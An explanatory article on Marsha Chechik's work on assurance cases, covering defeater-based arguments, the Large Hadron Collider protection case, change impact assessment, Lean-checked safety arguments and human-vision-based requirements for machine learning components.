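# Marsha Chechik on assurance cases for machine learning and AI systems

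## Marsha Chechik's career and what an assurance case is

Marsha Chechik is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who studies how engineers can justify believing that software is safe enough to use. She earned her doctorate at the University of Maryland in 1996, with a dissertation on automatically checking whether a software design is consistent with its requirements, and joined Toronto's Department of Computer Science the same year. According to the University of Toronto's *Marsha Chechik named ACM Fellow*, she chaired the department from 2019 to 2022 and has written more than 200 papers. Since 2024 she has chaired SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ACM named her a Fellow in its 2024 class for contributions to "formal reasoning for quality software development at scale".

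Formal reasoning here means formal methods, which are techniques for stating mathematically what a program must do and then proving that it does so. For example, a proof can establish that the signals on two crossing railway lines never both show green, whatever the order of events, while a tester can try only some of the orders. But much of what people want from software cannot be written as a formula. In *Congratulations to ACM Fellow Marsha Chechik!*, Taneea Agrawaal asked how formal reasoning can balance safety against adaptability and scalability, and Chechik replied that formal logic can express none of the three. A logic can express the requirement that a brake command arrives within 50 milliseconds, but whether a car that meets the requirement is safe depends on roads, drivers and everything else that could go wrong, so someone has to argue that the car is safe.

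In the abstract of a keynote, *Software Assurance in an Uncertain World*, Chechik (2019) described the limits of proof and testing. Proof needs a complete specification, which is either impossible or too expensive to write for most software that must cope with the open world. Testing is easier, but passing a finite set of tests doesn't formally justify a claim about all cases. In a later keynote, Chechik (2022) added that subsystems which are each safe may behave unsafely together, and that engineers easily miss cases. A developer who has proofs, test results and expert opinions therefore still has to explain why together they are enough. An assurance case presents that explanation in a form that other people can inspect.

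### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required quality. When that quality is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Each claim in the argument needs support from smaller claims or from evidence, which may be a test result, a proof, a document or an expert's judgment. Many claims in a safety case concern hazards, which are conditions of the system that could lead to harm.

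The practice grew up in Britain between the 1950s and the 1980s, after accidents that included a fire at a nuclear reactor. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, cars, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence among the other industries that now use it. An argument is useful because a regulator who receives ten thousand passed tests cannot tell from them which hazards they relate to, or whether some hazard has no test.

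The wording of ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has caused confusion about what a safety case is. Under one clause of the first edition, the safety case should progressively compile the documents that development produces, which could be read as only requiring manufacturers to file them. In *Safety Case Standards and Experience*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety pointed out that the standard defines a safety case as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that the evidence satisfies them. On that reading, a manufacturer that only files the documents does not conform. Tests can show that a car meets a requirement, but they cannot show that the list of requirements is complete. That takes a completeness claim, which is a claim that the list omits nothing that matters, and some account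 of how the engineers searched for omissions.

Engineers most often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Industrial users wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of abstraction, according to *The Goal Structuring Notation*, an account for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. A GSN diagram is roughly a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. "Strategy" boxes explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, and side boxes hold context, assumptions and justifications.

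### Building confidence by removing doubt

A tree of this kind shows reasons to believe the top claim but may not show reasons to doubt it, and a reader may not see which doubt a given test result was meant to settle. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed in *Eliminative Induction* (2013) that engineers write these doubts down. They call each one a defeater, meaning a stated reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or reasoning step.

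They illustrate three kinds of defeater with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Perhaps Tweety is a penguin, which is a counterexample to the conclusion (a rebutting defeater). Perhaps Tweety is a bat, so the premise is false (an undermining defeater). Or perhaps Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a juvenile, so the premise is true but the conclusion remains uncertain (an undercutting defeater).

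Eliminative argumentation, the method that grew out of this work, puts defeaters into the assurance case. Engineers raise confidence by answering them and leave the unanswered ones visible as residual risks. Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as a count, "i out of n". In their worked example, about whether the markings on a medical device's keypad are ambiguous, the engineers have answered four of six doubts. This count is not a probability of two thirds, and Goodenough and colleagues care more about the two open doubts than about the total. Even a full score means only that the team has answered every doubt it thought of. Goodenough and colleagues accept that more doubts are always possible and that at some point engineers decide they have dealt with enough.

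The method keeps the GSN tree and adds boxes for defeaters. GSN's maintainers have since made a partly similar change. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021) lists "Dialectic", a notation for challenges to an argument, among the changes in version 3.

### An assurance case for the Large Hadron Collider

Companies usually keep their assurance cases secret, so researchers have tended to test ideas on toy examples. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues used a real system and published the whole argument. The study appeared online in 2025 and in the 2026 volume of *Systems Engineering*. Chechik's co-authors were Torin Viger, Jeff Joyce and Simon Diemert of Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy (Viger is also at the University of Toronto), Claudio Menghi of the University of Bergamo, and Jan Uythoven,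 Markus Zerlauth and Lukas Felsberger of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider drives two beams of particles in opposite directions around 27-kilometre rings at nearly the speed of light. A single beam has the energy of an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots and can damage the machine if it strays from its path, which engineers call beam loss. About 4,000 monitors check for beam loss. While conditions are good, the monitors and other connected systems send a signal called the beam permit to the Beam Interlock System. If any of them withdraws the permit, the interlock alerts the Beam Dumping System, whose magnets divert the beam out of the ring and into a large graphite block.

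All of this must happen within 400 microseconds of a failure. The monitors have 80 microseconds to detect and report a loss, the interlock may need up to 120 to handle a permit signal, and the dump takes 178 at worst. The total is 378, only 22 below the limit, so the argument has to be exact about speed.

The top claim is that the protection system protects the collider against damage from potential beam losses. It splits into four claims, one for each main subsystem: the monitors, the interlock, the dumping system, and a set of controllers that supply values such as the current beam energy. A lower claim in the interlock's branch is that the interlock will pass on the loss of the beam permit in less than 100 microseconds. The team then asked which foreseeable failures could block or delay this message, and added four of them to the case as defeaters.

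One of the four is that something has damaged the permit loop, the line that carries the signal, in a way that interferes with the message. The answer is that the loop has a second, redundant line and is also fail-safe. A healthy loop carries a 10 MHz signal for as long as the permit holds, while a damaged one carries neither that signal nor noise. The dumping system treats the absence of a signal as a request to dump the beam, so damage to the line triggers the safe action. The absence of noise matters because noise that happened to imitate the healthy signal would prevent the dump. The evidence at the bottom of this branch is a CERN document on the interlock's architecture.

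The branch still depends on a completeness claim. Answering four defeaters supports the claim about speed only if no fifth kind of failure matters.

Defeaters also led the team to links between subsystems. One claim in the branch on the dumping system is that absorbers will safely take up stray particles. Their heat capacity is sufficient for a beam of normal density, but the dumping system does not control the density. The developers recorded an abnormal beam as a defeater and found the answer in the branch on the monitors. They made six such links between branches, all beneath defeaters. Chechik had described this problem in 2022, when she wrote about parts that are safe separately but not together. The links are probably the study's best evidence that writing down doubts helps, but no second team built the case without defeaters, so nobody knows whether ordinary review would have found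 them too.

### Cost and results

Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs and one doctoral student built the case from eight papers and four technical reports, all public. They spent two weeks collecting and studying the material and about seven weeks writing. Five other engineers then reviewed the result for two weeks. The work took 91.9 workdays. The finished case has 506 nodes, including 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 70 pieces of evidence.

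The team sorted the defeaters by how well the public documents dealt with them. Three senior CERN experts then checked the sorting and edited the case directly, and 27 defeaters changed category.

| How the public documents treat the doubt | Before CERN's review | After |
|---|---|---|
| Well understood: precise on both the doubt and its answer | 13 | 23 |
| Understood: doubt detailed, answer not simple or obvious | 50 | 57 |
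| Some understanding: risk addressed, doubt not spelled out | 24 | 14 |
| Not explored | 6 | 3 |
| Residual risk: no mitigation found | 9 | 7 |
| Not relevant | 3 | 1 |

After the review, 104 defeaters counted as relevant, and the documents covered 94 of them to some degree. (Viger and colleagues print 95, but their figures sum to 94.) The study's main finding is the remaining ten doubts, which CERN's experts confirmed as relevant but the public documents did not detail.

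Viger and colleagues also calculated precision and recall. The experts agreed that all 102 defeaters the team had called relevant were relevant, so precision was 1. The team had identified 102 of the 108 known relevant defeaters as relevant, so recall was 0.94. Of the six it missed, two were defeaters the team had written down but labelled irrelevant, three were claims that CERN's experts turned into defeaters, and one was a new concern that the monitors might process the beam's energy incorrectly.

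It is easy to read too much into the recall figure, because its denominator includes only the hazards the team listed and those the reviewers added. A hazard that nobody thought of does not lower the score. The reviewers also started from a finished argument. The comparison would have been a much harder test if they had first written their own list without seeing the team's.

It is also unclear how much the ten defeaters show. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large* (2023), an earlier report on the same case by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, including Chechik, described ten defeaters as exposing unmitigated risks in the protection system. The later wording is rightly more careful, because the machine may have protections that the twelve public documents don't describe. During the review, CERN's experts explained how the system already dealt with three of the six "not explored" doubts and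 two of the nine residual risks. Similarly, when Rees, Casey and colleagues derived 19 performance indicators from the case in *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation* (2023), CERN's experts found them reasonable and largely covered by the system that already analyses the collider's data after each run. Rees and colleagues took this as support for the method, but it also suggests that CERN learned little from the indicators. Viger and colleagues list changes to the assurance case after the review, but none to the collider.

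The evaluation was also not independent. Three of the eight authors work for Critical Systems Labs, which makes Socrates, the software the team used to build the case. The three CERN authors are also the experts whom Millet and colleagues thank for reviewing the case. However, outsiders can examine the case, and it has since been used to test defeaters written by language models.

Viger and colleagues call the 91.9 workdays of effort negligible compared with roughly ten years of construction for the collider and about 200 million dollars for its protection system. The workdays measure the labour of four people while the ten years are calendar time, so the two are not directly comparable, and the total leaves out the hours of CERN's reviewers. Still, the case clearly took little effort for a project of that size. Judging whether it was worth having would require giving another team the same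 92 days and a different technique, such as fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Viger and colleagues say that comparison was outside the study's scope. They add that assurance cases should organise the results of such analyses, not replace them.

They also acknowledge that they studied only one system and that their scores may not capture usefulness well. Because the collider is mature and unusually well documented, they expect lower precision and recall on other systems. Engineers normally write an assurance case while they are still designing the system, so the argument has to change with the design. Each change requires change impact assessment, which means working out which parts of the case to recheck or rewrite, and the 91.9 days include none of that work.

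## Keeping safety arguments current and checking their logic, 2016 to 2025

*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate by Borg and colleagues that an engineer spends an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on change impact assessment. The engineers seemed to have more trouble with requirements, specifications and test cases than with finding the affected code.

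Sahar Kokaly, then a doctoral student at McMaster University in Canada, worked on automating part of this job with Rick Salay and Chechik at Toronto and Mark Lawford and Tom Maibaum at McMaster. A first version dates from 2016. According to its abstract, reproduced in the research library CPS-VO, the output is a partial new assurance case with guidelines for completing it, so an engineer still has to finish the argument.

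### Following a change through the argument

The method works only if designers have described the system in models, which are diagrams that software can read. For example, a class diagram shows a system's parts and how they relate. The safety case is also a model, a GSN tree. Engineers record links between the safety case and the system models, such as from a claim about a switch to that switch in the class diagram.

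Kokaly and colleagues take their example from ISO 26262. A controller opens a car's power sliding door when the driver asks, but only if a second controller reports a speed of 15 km/h or less. A redundant switch also cuts power to the door's actuator above that speed. Suppose the manufacturer removes this switch.

The algorithm starts with the old and new models, the safety case, the links and a list of what the designers added, deleted or modified. It determines which links still hold in the new design, then searches both versions of the system for everything that depends on a changed part. Here it finds the door controller, because the class diagram connects the controller to the redundant switch.

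Next, the algorithm follows the links into the safety case. If an element refers directly to a deleted or modified part, the algorithm marks it "revise", because its wording may no longer make sense. One claim, for instance, is that the speed controller sends accurate information to the redundant switch, which no longer exists. If an element refers only to a part that depends on the change, the algorithm marks it "recheck", because the claim may have become false even though its wording still makes sense. The algorithm then spreads the "recheck" mark through the argument, from evidence to the claims it supports and from smaller claims to larger ones. It marks everything else "reuse".

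For the sliding door, the result is eight elements to revise (four claims and four pieces of evidence) and four to recheck.

Removing one part can also raise the demands on another. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D by the rigour they need, with D the highest. Because the door had two independent safeguards, the standard let the door's designers split a level C requirement into a level B requirement on the controller and a level A requirement on the switch. Without the switch, the controller's requirement rises to C. The controller's old test results may still be accurate but too weak for that level, so the engineer might have to add tests that compare the code with the model.

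The basic algorithm ignores these levels and marks more elements than necessary. Kokaly and colleagues propose six refinements, one of which adds the standard's rules about levels. Another records which kinds of change matter to each claim. If the designers add "stuck" to the door's possible states, a claim about what happens when the door is "not closed" needs to be rechecked, but a claim about what happens when it is open does not. An expert has to record these sensitivities, and a wrong entry could hide a real effect.

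Kokaly and colleagues calculate the benefit of only one refinement, which links individual names inside a claim to parts of the system. If a revision takes two units of effort and a recheck takes one, the refinement reduces the estimated effort for the sliding-door change from 48 units to 28. The engineer still has to look at the same twelve elements, and the reduction comes from having fewer names to revise in four of them.

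### What the method costs and what it misses

In *Managing Assurance Cases in Model Based Software Systems*, a thesis that Maibaum and Chechik supervised, Kokaly (2019) tested the method on a lane management system, which helps a car stay in its lane. The system had nine design models and a safety case of 100 elements. The tool MMINT-A ran the algorithm and displayed the marks on the argument.

| Change to the design | Elements to revise | Elements to recheck | Estimated cost in units |
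|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the audible alarm | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Modify the path prediction system | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Modify the "turn off" function in one subsystem | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Modify the "turn off" function in another subsystem | 0 | 28 | 28 |

Changing the path prediction system affected more of the argument than removing the alarm did, even though no element of the safety case linked directly to that system. An engineer who searched for the system's name would have missed all 20 affected elements. This is the best evidence in the case study for following indirect links.

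The headline figures are less convincing. Kokaly reports that the tool reduces effort by 72% to 82% compared with a manual assessment, for which the thesis assumes 100 units of effort, one for every element. Kokaly concedes that this overestimates the manual effort. The comparison also leaves out the work of creating the links, which Kokaly did by hand and only where they were apparent. No engineer independently listed the elements that each change affected, so the percentages show how much the tool marked but not whether it marked the right elements.

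Missing links are the more serious problem. Kokaly and colleagues describe the algorithm as sound, meaning that it misses no affected element, but this holds only if the recorded links are complete. If a claim depends on a changed part and nobody recorded the link, the algorithm can mark the claim for reuse even though the change may affect it. Kokaly notes that engineers find the links laborious to create and maintain.

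The method also cannot detect when a new part needs a new claim. Suppose the designers add a phone app that opens the sliding door. The algorithm can mark old claims that the app affects, but it won't reveal that the safety case has nothing about a stranger using the app. The algorithm also treats every claim as either true or false. When a piece of evidence changes, it marks the claim that the evidence supports for rechecking, but it cannot record that the claim has become less certain.

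### Making uncertainty explicit

Keeping an argument up to date is of limited use if its reasoning is poor. In the 2019 keynote, Chechik described practical assurance as more inductive than deductive. True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deductive argument, but they only make the conclusion of an inductive argument likely. For example, a thousand successful tests make it likely that the next run will succeed, but don't guarantee it.

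Chechik wrote the paper accompanying the keynote with Salay, Viger, Kokaly and Rahimi. They distinguish four sources of uncertainty:

- **The specification** may be incomplete, inconsistent or ambiguous, often because the people who wanted the system and the people who built it misunderstood each other.
- **The environment** may not behave as the designers assumed. Software might infer that an aircraft is on the runway because its wheels are turning, for example.
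- **The system** may contain errors, or its developers may have had to choose a platform without enough information. They may also have used a verification tool outside the conditions in which its results hold.
- **The argument** may not justify the confidence that people place in it, even if every test and proof it cites is correct.

They argue that the assurance case should unify software development. Designers, testers and verification specialists would all use it to record what they are unsure about, what they have done about it and how confident they are. The paper supports this argument with worked examples, including a pedestrian detector, rather than experiments. In *Uncertainty, Modeling and Safety Assurance*, Chechik, Kokaly and colleagues (2020) then set out a vision for a framework to manage uncertainty in assurance cases.

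One of the 2019 examples combines two ways of finding faults in code. A static analyser scans a program without running it and lists possible faults, some of which are false alarms. A model checker then searches the program's possible behaviours for each fault. If it proves that the fault cannot occur, the engineers remove it from the list. If it finds the fault, they learn what conditions trigger it. An assurance case that only cited both tools would leave questions unanswered, such as whether the tools assumed the same operating conditions and what the engineers should conclude if the model checker runs out of memory before it reaches an answer.

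### The lane-management argument, before and after

The paper illustrates rigorous reasoning with a partial safety case for a lane management system. The first version splits the top claim by subsystem, on the grounds that the whole system is safe if each subsystem is safe. This relies on the unstated assumption that safe subsystems cannot be dangerous in combination. The argument also does not include a claim that the list of subsystems is complete.

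Further down, the first version splits the claim about each subsystem by hazard, without naming the hazards. It claims that each list of hazards is complete, but supports this only by saying that nobody has evidence of others, which is an argument from ignorance. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon explains when such reasoning is acceptable, using the example of a householder who claims that there is no car in the garage. If the householder has opened the door and looked, seeing no car is good evidence. The lane-management argument does not describe an equivalent search for other hazards.

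The second version names two hazards, H1 and H2, and starts with them. It has four main claims:

- G1: the lane management system is safe.
- G2: the engineers have adequately mitigated H1.
- G4: the engineers have adequately mitigated H2.
- G3C: only H1 and H2 are prevalent enough to defeat G1.

The reasoning step is then

G3C ⇒ ((G2 ∧ G4) ⇒ G1)

where ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". In words, if H1 and H2 are the only hazards that matter, then mitigating both makes the system safe. A reviewer who accepts this step can concentrate on whether G2, G4 and G3C are true. Nobody has become more certain that the list of hazards is complete, but the doubt now sits in a claim that someone has to support.

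Below this, the second version splits each hazard by subsystem, with a completeness claim for each split. Changing the order makes the argument easier to defend because the engineers only have to show that they have found every subsystem relevant to a particular hazard, not that safe subsystems always add up to a safe system. Chechik and co-authors suggest that engineers could also choose the order so that likely design changes affect claims low in the tree, leaving more of the argument intact.

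### Checking a step with Lean

A person can check one small formula by eye, but a large safety case contains many such steps. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows. Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021) showed how to use Lean on parts of an assurance case in *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, the slides for a January talk. The same five researchers followed in October with a conference paper, *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2021).

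Each claim must state that every member of some set S has a property P. Engineers then break the claim into smaller ones, and the breakdown is deductive if the smaller claims together imply the original.

The most relevant kind of breakdown for completeness claims is domain decomposition, which divides the set. As Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, define it, the engineers choose subsets X₁, …, Xₙ and claim that P holds for every member of each. For the argument to be valid, the subsets must cover the whole of S:

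S ⊆ X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

Because the subsets cover S, any member x of S belongs to at least one of them. The claim about that subset then implies that x has property P, so P holds throughout S.

In the lane-management example, S would be the set of relevant hazards and P would be "the engineers have adequately mitigated this hazard". One subset would contain H1 and the other H2. If the engineers also put a third hazard, H3, in S but forget to cover it, they will be unable to prove completeness, and Lean will not accept the argument. If they have never thought of H3, they will leave it out of S as well, and Lean will accept a valid proof about the wrong set of hazards.

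Engineers can also split the property without splitting the set. Murphy and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that a vending machine never restarts before someone has paid. They split it into two smaller claims: the machine doesn't serve before payment, and it doesn't restart before serving. If nobody ever pays, there is no payment for the serving to come before, so the machine could give away a drink and restart without breaking either smaller claim. This gap is easy to miss in English, but a proof checker exposes it, because the rule that they give Lean for turning "no serving before payment" into "payment comes first" requires that a payment occur at some point.

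Users of MMINT-A draw a model of the system and choose properties from a catalogue of about 30 patterns, such as "this event always precedes that one". The tool translates the choices into Lean, so users do not have to write the code themselves. It then searches for a proof, but may find only part of one.

A safety argument that includes a successful proof still depends heavily on human judgment. Murphy and colleagues give the example of a claim that a system always reaches a safe state after an alarm. A model checker can establish that a model of the system satisfies a formula, but the argument also needs claims that the formula captures the English requirement and that the model checker's result is reliable. In the example, expert opinion supports both of these claims.

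Chechik's group developed the approach into a framework called ForeMoSt, which they described in a 2023 journal article. Using case studies from the research literature, they showed that it could add to and validate existing assurance cases, support work on systems with large models and handle several types of model. These results show that the approach is feasible, but not that engineers who use it make fewer mistakes or produce safer systems.

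### Families of products

Manufacturers often sell a system as a family of versions. A family with 20 optional features can contain more than a million products, too many to write a safety case for each. Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021) extended change impact assessment to whole families and used Lean to prove the extension correct. Murphy and colleagues did the same for writing the safety argument, and added a way to find which parts of the argument a change to the family affects. They tried their methods on a family of medical devices.

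Engineers write one shared argument and label its elements with the features that each depends on. To obtain the argument for a particular product, they keep the elements whose labels match that product's features. An analysis of the whole family is correct if it gives every product the same result as analysing that product alone:

f↑(x)|c = f(x|c)

Here x is the family, c is a choice of features, and "|c" means picking out the product with those features. The original analysis is f, and f↑ is the version for families. The equation guarantees only that the two agree, so if the original analysis fails to find an effect because a link is missing, the family version will too.

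### The dispute over formal arguments

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, is the best-known advocate of checking safety arguments by machine. In *Formalism in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2010) proposed that suitable formal languages could make this possible. By Graydon's account, Rushby accepted that some parts of a safety case depend on expert judgment or on lists that may be incomplete. Machines would check the rest, leaving experts more time for those parts. Evaluators could also remove an assumption and see whether the proof failed. The 2019 keynote paper describes Rushby as a proponent of completely deductive reasoning, in which people use judgment to assess the premises and every later step follows logically.

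In slides from a later talk, Rushby (2017) argued for separating the soundness of an assurance case from its strength. Many researchers had proposed methods for calculating a confidence score for an assurance case. Graydon and Holloway, both of NASA, tested 12 of these methods by changing the proposers' own examples, and found that every method could give implausible results. Rushby attributed this to the methods treating an assurance case as a collection of evidence and ignoring its logic.

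Bandur and McDermid took a more moderate position, which they called "formal modulo engineering expertise". They formalised part of GSN's logic to find the conditions that an internally consistent argument must meet. For example, the assumptions attached to a claim must not contradict each other or the claim's context. Chechik and co-authors lean towards this position. In 2019 they wanted the argument's structure to be fully formal, but accepted that the argument ultimately rests on human judgment. Murphy and colleagues went further in their 2021 slides, describing full formalisation as neither realistic nor desirable, partly because people with different backgrounds need to understand the argument.

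Graydon doubted that even partial formalisation was worthwhile. In a survey of 20 papers from 1992 to 2014, Graydon found no substantial evidence that formalising assurance arguments helped, or that the errors it could catch were common. Greenwell and colleagues had found 45 instances of fallacies in three real safety arguments, including ambiguous language, missing evidence and reasons that didn't support the claim. None of the seven kinds they found was strictly a fallacy of logical form, the kind a proof checker detects.

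Graydon uses a fictional company called the Desert Bank to show what a proof checker misses. The Desert Bank is a bank, and banks are next to rivers, so a computer would derive that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but "bank" has two meanings. Safety arguments can go wrong in the same way if, for instance, two teams use "failure" differently.

Graydon's criticism also applies to the lane-management example. An argument that the engineers looked for hazards properly and dealt with those they found is inductive. It becomes deductive if they replace the first premise with "we have identified all hazards", but for Graydon this only moves the uncertainty into that premise. Chechik and co-authors would agree that the uncertainty remains, since their aim was to make it visible. The deductive version seems easier to challenge, because a reviewer can see the completeness claim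 and ask how the engineers searched for hazards.

However, Chechik and co-authors made the improvement in 2019 without Lean, by writing down the missing claims and reorganising the argument. A template on paper that always required a completeness claim might provide much of the same benefit. Lean has a clearer advantage for claims about the order of events, where a plausible English argument can omit a necessary condition, as in the vending machine example.

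The case for machine checking would be stronger if human reviewers often missed formal fallacies. Murphy and colleagues cite Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) for their view that manual review is unreliable. Greenwell's two reviewers each missed fallacies that the other found, but these were not the kind that Lean detects. Graydon proposed an experiment in which one group of volunteers would look for every kind of fallacy, while another would look only for informal ones and leave the formal ones to a machine. Researchers could then compare how long the groups took and count the formal fallacies that people missed. Graydon also wanted to test whether managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors could still understand the argument once it was written in logic.

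## Requirements and arguments for machine learning and autonomous agents, 2019 to 2026

Lean can check an argument only after someone has stated exactly what the system must do, and engineers often use machine learning because they cannot state this. For example, nobody has a definition of "pedestrian" that a computer could apply to the pixels of an image from a car's camera, so developers train a program on thousands of labelled pictures. The car's assurance case still needs claims about this program, so it needs requirements that engineers can check without defining a pedestrian.

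### The pedestrian detector

Chechik, Salay and co-authors sketched one answer in their 2019 keynote paper. Their example is a neural network that detects objects ahead of a car, classifies each as a pedestrian or something else, and draws a box around each pedestrian. The car must always keep a safe distance from pedestrians, so the paper sets a limit on each of three kinds of error: classifying a pedestrian as something else, missing one altogether, and reporting one where there is none. The limits are left as symbols because their values depend on the software that plans the car's path. For instance, a planner that combines several camera frames before braking could tolerate more misses per frame than one that reacts to each frame alone.

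Test results support the three claims. Since no test set covers every image, the safety case has a second branch, which argues that the developers followed a rigorous method. This branch relies on a framework by Czarnecki and Salay that lists seven sources of uncertainty in machine perception, and the example develops two of them.

The first is scenario coverage, or whether the training images show pedestrians in enough different situations. Census data support the claim that the images cover the population's ages and ethnicities, and a standard catalogue of human postures supports the same claim about poses. An expert review supports the completeness claim, which is that these kinds of variation are sufficient, though both the developers and the reviewer may have overlooked people in wheelchairs.

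The other is model uncertainty, which arises because many networks can fit the same training images equally well and still disagree about new ones. Engineers can check properties that any good detector should have, such as never classifying an object more than nine feet tall as a pedestrian. They can also train several networks on the same data and measure how often they disagree. On the road, the car can act cautiously when disagreement is high. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the networks are right, because networks trained on the same images may share the same mistake.

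The example shows where each piece of evidence would go in the argument. It contains no measurements, so it can't show whether the evidence would be good enough.

### Human vision as the standard

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay, Chechik and colleagues proposed that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions about it, the change shouldn't affect a vision component's decisions either. Requirements written this way don't need to define the object in the image.

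This requires a measure of how much an image has changed. The settings of the editing software are a poor measure, because brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see while brightening a pale one makes it harder. Hu and colleagues instead define the visual change Δv between an original image x and an altered version x′:

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if people cannot see the change or it improves the image

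Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an existing score for an image's quality relative to the original. A score of 1 means no loss of quality, so Δv rises towards 1 as the image gets worse.

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, is that the component must be right at least as often on images altered up to a threshold t_c as on the originals. The second, prediction-preservation, is that the component must keep its original answer on images altered up to a threshold t_p at least as often as it does on images that have hardly changed. Engineers can check the second requirement without knowing the correct answers.

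An example in the paper shows how the two requirements differ. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, is given three photographs and six copies with altered brightness. It labels a third of the originals and a third of the copies correctly, so it meets correctness-preservation. But it keeps its original label on all three of the least altered copies and only five of the six overall, so it fails prediction-preservation. An assurance case would also need absolute limits on errors, like those for the pedestrian detector, because a classifier that is wrong two-thirds of the time can meet correctness-preservation.

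Hu and colleagues used a checklist of computer vision hazards to choose eight realistic types of image change: RGB colour values, contrast, blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise (random speckle). About 2,000 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw images for 200 milliseconds each and had to choose "car" or "not car". The main dataset, drawn from the ImageNet collection of photographs, had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each type of change. Five people judged each image, for a total of 80,000 judgments. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

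Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δv and set each threshold where human performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost, t_c was 0.84 and t_p was 0.91. A component that recognises cars must therefore be as accurate on frosted images as on clear ones up to a visual change of 0.84, and must keep its answers stable up to 0.91.

### How 13 classifiers performed

The check of ResNet50 with Gaussian noise shows how the test works. Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 photographs and added noise within the human threshold. ResNet50's accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy versions, an estimated shortfall of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To establish compliance with 95% confidence, the upper end of the estimate must be zero or less. Here it is

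0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

which is above zero, so the check does not show that ResNet50 complies.

None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements at 95% confidence, but this is less bad than it sounds because the test is very strict. The ResNet50 check has an uncertainty margin of about one percentage point, so to pass, the classifier would have had to do a full point better on noisy images than on clean ones. It could not have done so, because it was already within half a point of perfect on the clean ones.

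The classifiers fell short by different amounts. Several trained on ImageNet came close to meeting the prediction-preservation requirement. Some of those tested on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller and blurrier images, did far worse. The accuracy of one, called RLAT, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

Hu and colleagues also compared their results with two existing benchmarks, which alter images at five preset strengths. For frost, blur and Gaussian noise, the ImageNet benchmark does not cover the full range that people tolerate. The rankings also differed. A classifier that ranked second of seven on the CIFAR-10 benchmark for JPEG compression also ranked second for correctness-preservation but last for prediction-preservation, an inconsistency that testing accuracy alone would not have revealed.

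Another of their examples is less convincing. The ImageNet classifier that did best on the benchmark under Gaussian noise came second to last for prediction-preservation, but the shortfalls of all six classifiers lay between −0.0002 and 0.0011, a range so narrow that it hardly supports a ranking.

These classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The method is still usable because it treats the component as a black box, but its thresholds apply only to images like those in the human experiment. For frost on CIFAR-10, t_c was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A manufacturer that switched to a camera with a different resolution might have to repeat the experiment.

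It is also debatable whether human performance is the right standard. For safety, the bigger worry seems to be that it is too low, though Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem too hard for machines to match. People crash in bad weather, and someone who glimpses a picture for a fifth of a second sets a lower standard than an attentive driver. The requirements also don't apply above the threshold, even though the car may still be moving.

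In *DecompoVision* (2023), Hu, Marsso and colleagues extended the approach to object detection and segmentation. These tasks, such as finding every car in a street or tracing each car's outline, are more complex than recognising that an image contains a car. The researchers split a complex vision task into a sequence of simpler ones, so that engineers can analyse each separately and reuse the results.

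### AMLAS and AMLAS-r

Requirements and test results still have to be built into a safety argument. The University of York's AMLAS process provides a way to do this for machine learning components in autonomous systems. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a road sign detector. Chechik did not co-write the paper.

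AMLAS has six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its environment and the hazards to which it could contribute.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Set requirements for the data and check that the data meet them.
4. Train the model and justify how the developers did so.
5. Verify the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Check that the component still meets the safety requirements once it is part of the full system.

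The first stage matters because the same kind of error can have different consequences. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reads a sign for a motorway exit as applying to the main carriageway, the car may stop abruptly in fast traffic. The third stage addresses the missing specification. Paterson and colleagues treat the data as encoding what the component should do, so any flaws in the data are also flaws in the specification.

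Each stage has a GSN pattern with blanks for system-specific details, and the completed patterns together form the component's safety case. Results from one stage can require changes to others. For example, if verification reveals failures in low light, the engineers may need to revise the requirements and collect more data.

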